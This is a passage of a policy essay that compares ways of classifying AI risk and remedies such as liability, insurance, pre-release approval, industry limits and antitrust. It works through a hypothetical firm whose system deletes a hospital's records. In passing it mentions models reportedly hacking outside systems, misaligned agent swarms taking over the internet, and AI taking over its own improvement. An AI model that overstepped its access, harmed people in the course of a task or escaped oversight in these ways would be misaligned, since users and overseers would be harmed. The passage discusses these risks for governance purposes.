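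The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks, comes closer to recording the facts separately. Its researchers code each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intent (whether it is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). For the first version, in August 2024, they had coded 777 risks. They attributed 51% to AI systems and 34% to humans, classed 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it. The rest were unclear or fitted neither option. The database has since grown to more than 1,600 risks, so these shares have probably changed. Grey and Segerie cite it as evidence that many risks do not fit neatly into one category. The percentages measure how often authors describe a kind of risk, which is not necessarily how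 likely it is.

Coders could classify Firm A in this database in two opposite ways. A coder who looked at the system's deletion of the records would enter "AI, unintentional, after deployment". A coder who looked at the managers' decision might enter "human, intentional, before deployment", because the managers expected some damage while pursuing sales. Both would be following the rules, but the label "intentional" would group A with people who use AI to attack hospitals on purpose. The repository also has a separate list of subjects, which includes competitive dynamics, so a coder could still record the race.

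| Classification | Where firm A's case goes | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Accident with structural causes | What A knew |
| Critch and Russell | Willful indifference | A's fear of B |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, perhaps also organisational risk and rogue AI | What A knew |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment, amplified by race dynamics and indifference | How much A's restraint would have helped |
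| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake, and structural if B would have done the same harm | What A knew |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | A's knowledge and its fear of B |
| MIT AI Risk Repository (causal coding) | Depends on whether the coder looks at the deletion or the launch | A's fear of B |

### Three repairs compared

A regulator could improve on a single label in at least three ways: allow several labels for one event, add a category for reckless release, or drop the labels and ask separately what the developer knew and how far the harm depended on its release. Two more imaginary firms help to compare these options. Firm C is in the same race as A, and its system has the same fault, but C ran every available test and found nothing. Firm D has no competitors, knows its system has such a fault, and releases it anyway to meet a sales target. For A and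 C, suppose that a rival whose system shares the fault was 90% likely to release its system regardless of what they did.

| Release | Several labels | Added category | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: knew of the fault, rival close | Accident and structural | Reckless release | Reckless; most of the risk would have remained |
| C: could not have known, rival close | Accident and structural | Accident | Blameless; most of the risk would have remained |
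| D: knew of the fault, no rival | Accident | Reckless release | Reckless; the risk depended almost entirely on D |

Allowing several labels per incident is the easiest fix to adopt. An existing database needs only a second tick box, and nobody has to decide whether A's case was "mostly" one thing. Engineers and competition specialists can both find the case in a search. But A and C get identical labels, although one knew of the danger and the other could not have known. Totals also become harder to interpret. If 100 incidents have 60 accident labels, 50 structural labels and 30 misuse labels, half the incidents are labelled structural, but structural causes may have played only a minor part in some of them.

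If coders can add labels freely, other people can also quote those labels selectively. A's press office could mention only "structural" and a victim's lawyer only "accident", and both would be quoting the official record. Coders may also disagree more often. If two coders agree on each label 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent from label to label, they will choose the same combination of three labels only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

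A category for reckless release would separate A from C and name the most important fact, that the developer knew of the danger. Evan Murphy proposed the word "recklessness" in the discussion of Krueger's post. He accepted Bensinger's point that researchers might not feel reckless, and suggested "catastrophic accident risk" if the problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor. That phrase makes the harm sound serious but doesn't indicate whether anyone knew of the danger.

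Bensinger's objection applies more strongly to a warning to researchers than to a finding about a past release, which can rest on evidence that does not match how the managers felt. This category is also hard to apply in practice, because an official must first establish what the developer knew, which can take years of litigation. Until then, the official would have to leave the case unclassified or call it an accident, so the category would include the fewest cases from the most recent releases, which a regulator most needs to understand. The category also treats A and D alike. The regulator could split it into "race-driven" and "other" reckless releases, but would then have to prove motive as well as knowledge.

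Krueger thinks people who want to distinguish accident from misuse "should just be more clear about exactly what they are talking about", and asking two separate questions is closest to that advice. The answers distinguish A from both C and D. They also rest on different evidence. A's test reports and emails show what its managers knew, while B's plans and test results show how much danger would have remained. An official can answer one question and mark the other "not yet known".

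The main loss is convenience. Five rungs on the ladder and three levels of dependence (little, about half or most of the harm) make 15 possible combinations, so a database of 100 incidents would have fewer than seven in each on average, too few to show much of a trend. The second answer is also an estimate of something that never happened, and A's managers will dispute it.

The two questions don't cover everything either. If a firm had B just as close behind it but would have launched early even without a rival, the answers would be the same as for A, so a regulator who needs to tell greed from fear also has to ask about motive. In a case like Grok's, an official would have to answer the questions separately for the users and the company. Engineers still need to know what the system did and why, and "misalignment" and "mistake" remain useful words for that.

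"Accident", "misuse" and "structural" are probably enough for a first report on the day of an incident, but problems start when that report becomes the permanent record. On the day, the three categories help an official decide which specialists to call, and the official can tick all three. Even Krueger accepts that separating accident from misuse was probably a useful simplification when Amodei and colleagues used it to introduce their research programme.

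For firm A, the permanent record could read: "The system deleted a hospital's records because of a fault that arose in training. The managers who approved the release had seen test results showing the fault. We estimate that 90% of the risk would have remained if they had waited, because firm B's system had the same fault and was 90% likely to go on sale." If firm B's emails later show that it would have waited too, the investigator would need to correct only the last sentence.

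## Choosing remedies that match the causes

The three labels suggest different remedies: better engineering for an accident, restraint or punishment for misuse, and rules for all competitors for structural risk. A regulator can judge each remedy by asking whether firm A would still have released its system if that remedy had been in place.

### Testing when the danger is already known

A test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, and A's managers released the system despite their test results. More testing might have changed their minds if it had shown that the fault was much worse than they thought. If it had only confirmed the earlier results, they would have faced the same decision with B even closer to launching.

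The same thing may have happened at a real developer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company already had warnings and mainly needed someone with the power to act on them.

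Engineering helps when it makes the repair quicker. If publicly funded research gave A a way to fix the fault in three weeks instead of several months, A could repair the system and still launch at about the same time as B. But nobody can count on such a method being ready when a firm needs it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly write of the Uber crash that more and better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the danger also required changing the pressures on the people involved.

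### Access limits and punishment

Checking customers' identities would not help, because A's system does damage that no user requests. A could limit sales to customers who keep good backups, but it would lose business, which its managers were trying to avoid.

Punishment is more promising, because A's managers were weighing money against risk, and a large enough penalty should change their decision. Whether existing penalties are large enough depends on how much A stands to gain, how likely the harm is, and how much A can pay.

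### When liability is too small to deter

Suppose an early release is worth $500 million to A and has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion, twice what A gains. If A had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would not release early.

But A can pay at most $5 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected liability is therefore 0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million, only half of what it gains, so it releases the system. Liability starts to deter A only when it can pay at least $10 billion.

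| Most that A can pay | A's expected liability | Does A release early? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $5 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $500 million | A gains nothing either way |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | No |

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term that Steven Shavell used as the title of a 1986 article. The table also assumes that victims always win in court. If they win only half the time, A must be able to pay $20 billion before liability deters it.

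The largest developers are much richer than A. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Either could probably find $10 billion. But a valuation mostly reflects hopes about future profits, which a disaster might destroy.

The harm could also be much larger than $20 billion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A 0.5% chance of $200 billion in harm has the same $1 billion expected cost as A's release, but liability would not deter a firm with $500 million to gain unless the firm could pay $100 billion. Liability also could not be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

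### Insurance and punitive damages

A government could require A to carry insurance for the full $20 billion before launching. An insurer that knew about the 5% risk would charge at least $1 billion, so A would do better to wait and repair the system. The victims of a disaster would also receive more than A could pay on its own.

This works only if the insurer knows what A knows. If the insurer believed the risk was 1%, it might charge $200 million, and A would buy the policy and launch. So the law would have to make A show its test results to the insurer. The law should probably also make the insurer pay victims even if A had hidden something, and let the insurer recover what it could from A.

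Private insurers may not offer that much cover for a danger with so little history. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each reactor operator buys a limited private policy, and all operators must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that policy covers. The two layers now provide roughly $16 billion. If A and B had to share the cost of each other's disasters, B would have a reason to care about A's testing. But the Act also caps the industry's liability, so it leaves the public exposed to the largest accidents.

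In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed another way to deter disasters too costly for any firm to pay for. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but the developer's conduct also risked a harm too large to compensate or insure. The developer would then pay for the larger risk after a near miss, while it still has money. Weil would allow such awards even when the developer was neither malicious nor reckless, and also supports compulsory insurance.

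Suppose we add a near miss to the example, so that A's release has a 5% chance of causing the $20 billion disaster, a 50% chance of causing a smaller incident that costs $100 million, and a 45% chance of doing no harm. After the disaster A could pay only $5 billion, leaving $15 billion unpaid, or $750 million on average (0.05 × $15 billion). A court could make A bear this average unpaid amount by adding $1.5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller incident ($750 million ÷ 0.5). A's expected liability would then be 0.05 × $5 billion + 0.5 × $1.6 billion = $1.05 billion, which equals the total expected harm, and A would not release.

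American courts might not allow an award of that size. The punitive damages in the example are 15 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. A's case is easier than most because many states already allow punitive damages for recklessness and A's own test results would help the court estimate the risk. But the proposal deters A only if A's managers expect such awards, and no court has yet made one in an AI case.

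### Approval before release

A regulator that can refuse a launch doesn't have to worry about whether A can pay. Its job is also easier when the developer already knows about the danger. If A has to hand over all its test results, the regulator can read about the fault without having to find it, and can tell A to repair the system before launch.

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his essay that month, he said that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing and would back it with substantial funding.

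Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the risk to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process that generic drug makers can't afford. That is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the tests, but a weaker reason to let A release a system that has failed A's own tests.

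Approval also delays safe systems. Suppose developers submit 100 systems a year, five of which have faults expected to cause $1 billion in harm each, and every review costs developers and users $30 million in delay. Reviewing all 100 costs $3 billion. If the reviewers catch all five faulty systems, they prevent $5 billion in expected harm, but if they catch only two, the reviews cost more than they save. If the regulator could narrow the list to 20 systems that included the faulty five, the reviews would cost only $600 million, and catching one faulty system would justify them.

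The US government has already delayed releases without a public process. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework the government uses to review frontier systems. If the standard is secret, A can't tell what it has to fix before applying, and outsiders can't check whether the government is treating A and B alike.

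### A rule that also binds the rival

In the example, A gains $500 million by releasing early. Suppose $400 million of this is the value of customers and investors that A would otherwise lose to B, and $100 million comes from selling the system sooner. If B also had to fix its system before launching, A would no longer lose the $400 million by waiting. A's expected liability of $250 million would then outweigh the remaining $100 million, so A would wait even though it can pay only $5 billion. It would still wait if it could pay just over $2 billion.

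The rule has to bind A as well, because A could otherwise launch while B waited and take B's customers. Suppose that doing so would again be worth $500 million, and that the regulator had a 60% chance of catching a breach. A already expects to pay $250 million in liability, so the expected penalty would have to exceed the other $250 million. The penalty itself would therefore have to exceed about $417 million (250 ÷ 0.6).

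If B is based abroad, A's government can still bar B from selling an unsafe system in A's country. B could keep selling elsewhere, so the rule protects A best when it covers the countries where both firms have most of their customers.

### What the law forbids in December 2026

None of the main American laws on frontier AI directly forbids developers from releasing a system they know is unsafe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. A large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

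SB 53 restricts releases indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy this law, states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. If OpenAI knowingly deployed such a model, California could penalise it for breaking its own rule. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and another developer could write a looser framework or include a competitor clause.

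The framework also covers only very large harms, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That would include the $20 billion disaster in the example, but probably not a fault that wipes one hospital's records, so A might not have to mention such a fault in its assessment of catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, first passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing amendments that removed this ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From 1 January 2027, the Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers,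 *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of what A gains by launching early, so it might persuade A to file a report but not to delay.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required such audits. An auditor could find that A's managers had ignored a test result, though an annual audit might come months after the launch.

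European law comes closest to a ban. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to fix, restrict or withhold it. They set their own criteria, as in California, but must justify them to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine would exceed A's $500 million gain only if A's annual turnover were above about $17 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost A much more than the fine.

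The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, a point still in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A maker can sometimes escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but A could not use this defence because its own tests found the defect.

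The directive still would not let the hospital recover the cost of its lost records, because only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because a doctor lacked those records could claim. But the directive works through compensation, so like any other liability rule, it is weaker when the harm exceeds what A can pay.

| Law | Does it forbid a knowingly unsafe release? | What else it does |
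|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the release breaks the developer's own framework | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No general ban, since the amendments removed it | Disclosure, incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | No general ban | Disclosure, independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes for signatories, if the risk is unacceptable by criteria they set themselves | Risk assessment, and a power to restrict or withdraw models |
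| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Compensation after an injury |

### The White House accord

Developers can also agree on safety measures among themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such collective norms need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, a technical way to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violators.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides part of the monitoring. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

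1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

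If A had followed these steps, its directors would have learned of the fault from someone other than the managers who wanted to launch. Executives would have found it harder to claim later that nobody had told them, and the directors could have stopped the release. But the directors answer to the same investors as the executives and would have known that B was about to launch, so they might have approved the release too.

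The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu notes that it refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks treated it as a success, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it "a start".

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. A regulator should check whether those standards specify what a company must do when its auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a launch. If they don't, A could comply fully and still release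 the system.

### Limits for the whole industry

In an essay published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which every developer could measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score usually means a more capable model. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's scores, which Pachocki gives on a logarithmic scale, have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Developers would stop at the first limit until they could understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

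Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. Scores are also difficult to compare because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do, which lowers the Anthropic models' score per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

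Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error score of 1,040. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its score is 0.80 per token. The other divides it into 1,800, so its score is 0.58, and it seems to have passed a limit of 0.68 although it predicts no better. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training.

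Even with a perfect measure, a limit on how capable models can become would not be enough to stop firm A. It would slow the race as a whole, but both A and B could still release faulty systems below the limit. Pachocki also wants developers to share testing standards and to check one another's arguments that a model is safe. These steps would apply more directly to A's release.

Amodei's September essay focuses on the pace of development. He proposes three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

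*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. If A had done the same, an outsider would have known about the fault before the launch, though A's managers could still have overruled that person unless the law or a contract prevented it.

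Developers' support for slowing down is more useful if it holds even when a rival refuses to slow down. Sam Altman backed Pachocki's essay and has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. In an earlier podcast, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said only that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In July, some OpenAI researchers signed an open letter which, according to Fortune, says the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across all the leading developers, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them.

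### Antitrust and verification

A and B could agree to wait three months, but that might violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts generally treat agreements to limit output this way, and that a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

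Arguing that the pause made people safer might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided that competition was good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to take that risk. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If A and B's delay cost customers $100 million, the two firms could owe $300 million, and the customers could collect all of it from A. That is more than the $250 million A expects to pay for releasing a dangerous system.

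The design of an agreement to pause affects both its legal risk and its effectiveness. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after fixing the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little reason for other companies to follow the first. A formal agreement is legally riskier. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The terms that make a pause effective, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

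The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a joint inquiry in February 2026 into their guidance on collaboration among competitors. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead had suggested the agencies could say they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the inquiry that the central question was whether a collaboration would harm consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing test methods would probably meet that standard more easily than agreeing on launch dates.

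Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A government that wanted A and B to wait could therefore help most by ordering both to wait.

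A and B would also each need to know that the other was keeping its promise. Checking whether a company has released a model is easy, but checking whether it has secretly kept training one requires access to its computers and staff. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Better verification also makes smaller penalties effective. If inspectors raised the chance of catching A from 60% to 90%, the penalty needed in the earlier example would fall from about $417 million to about $278 million.

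Verification is hardest between countries that distrust each other, because an inspector might also be a spy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But AI models are harder to track than missile launchers, which a government can count from space, because a model is a file that a company can copy. Amodei's second essay welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China. This could help both sides react to an accident, but it would not show whether either was exercising restraint.

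### Whether structural remedies let individuals off

Lawmakers can treat A's release as a failure of the rules, and write rules for the next release, without excusing the managers who approved A's.

Rules for the whole industry can also make individuals easier to blame. In American tort law, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. A's victims might then need to show only that A launched before its system met the standard and that the fault injured them, instead of having to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done. A's managers could no longer argue that B would have launched next month, because B would have been breaking the law too.

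A government can attach personal duties to a structural rule. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for AI could require a named executive to certify that the company had disclosed every serious fault its tests had found. This would also help when the company can't pay for the harm it causes, because an executive who might go to prison has a reason to be careful regardless of the company's finances.

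However, approval can protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before its sale blocked many state-law claims by patients the device had injured. If Congress created an approval system for AI, it should specify whether victims could still sue and withdraw any protection from a developer that had hidden test results.

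An investigator can also ask what A's managers did about the rules before the launch. Their complaint about competition would at least be sincere if they had asked legislators for a standard that also bound B. If they had paid lobbyists to defeat such a standard, they would share responsibility for the competitive pressure they later blamed for the launch.
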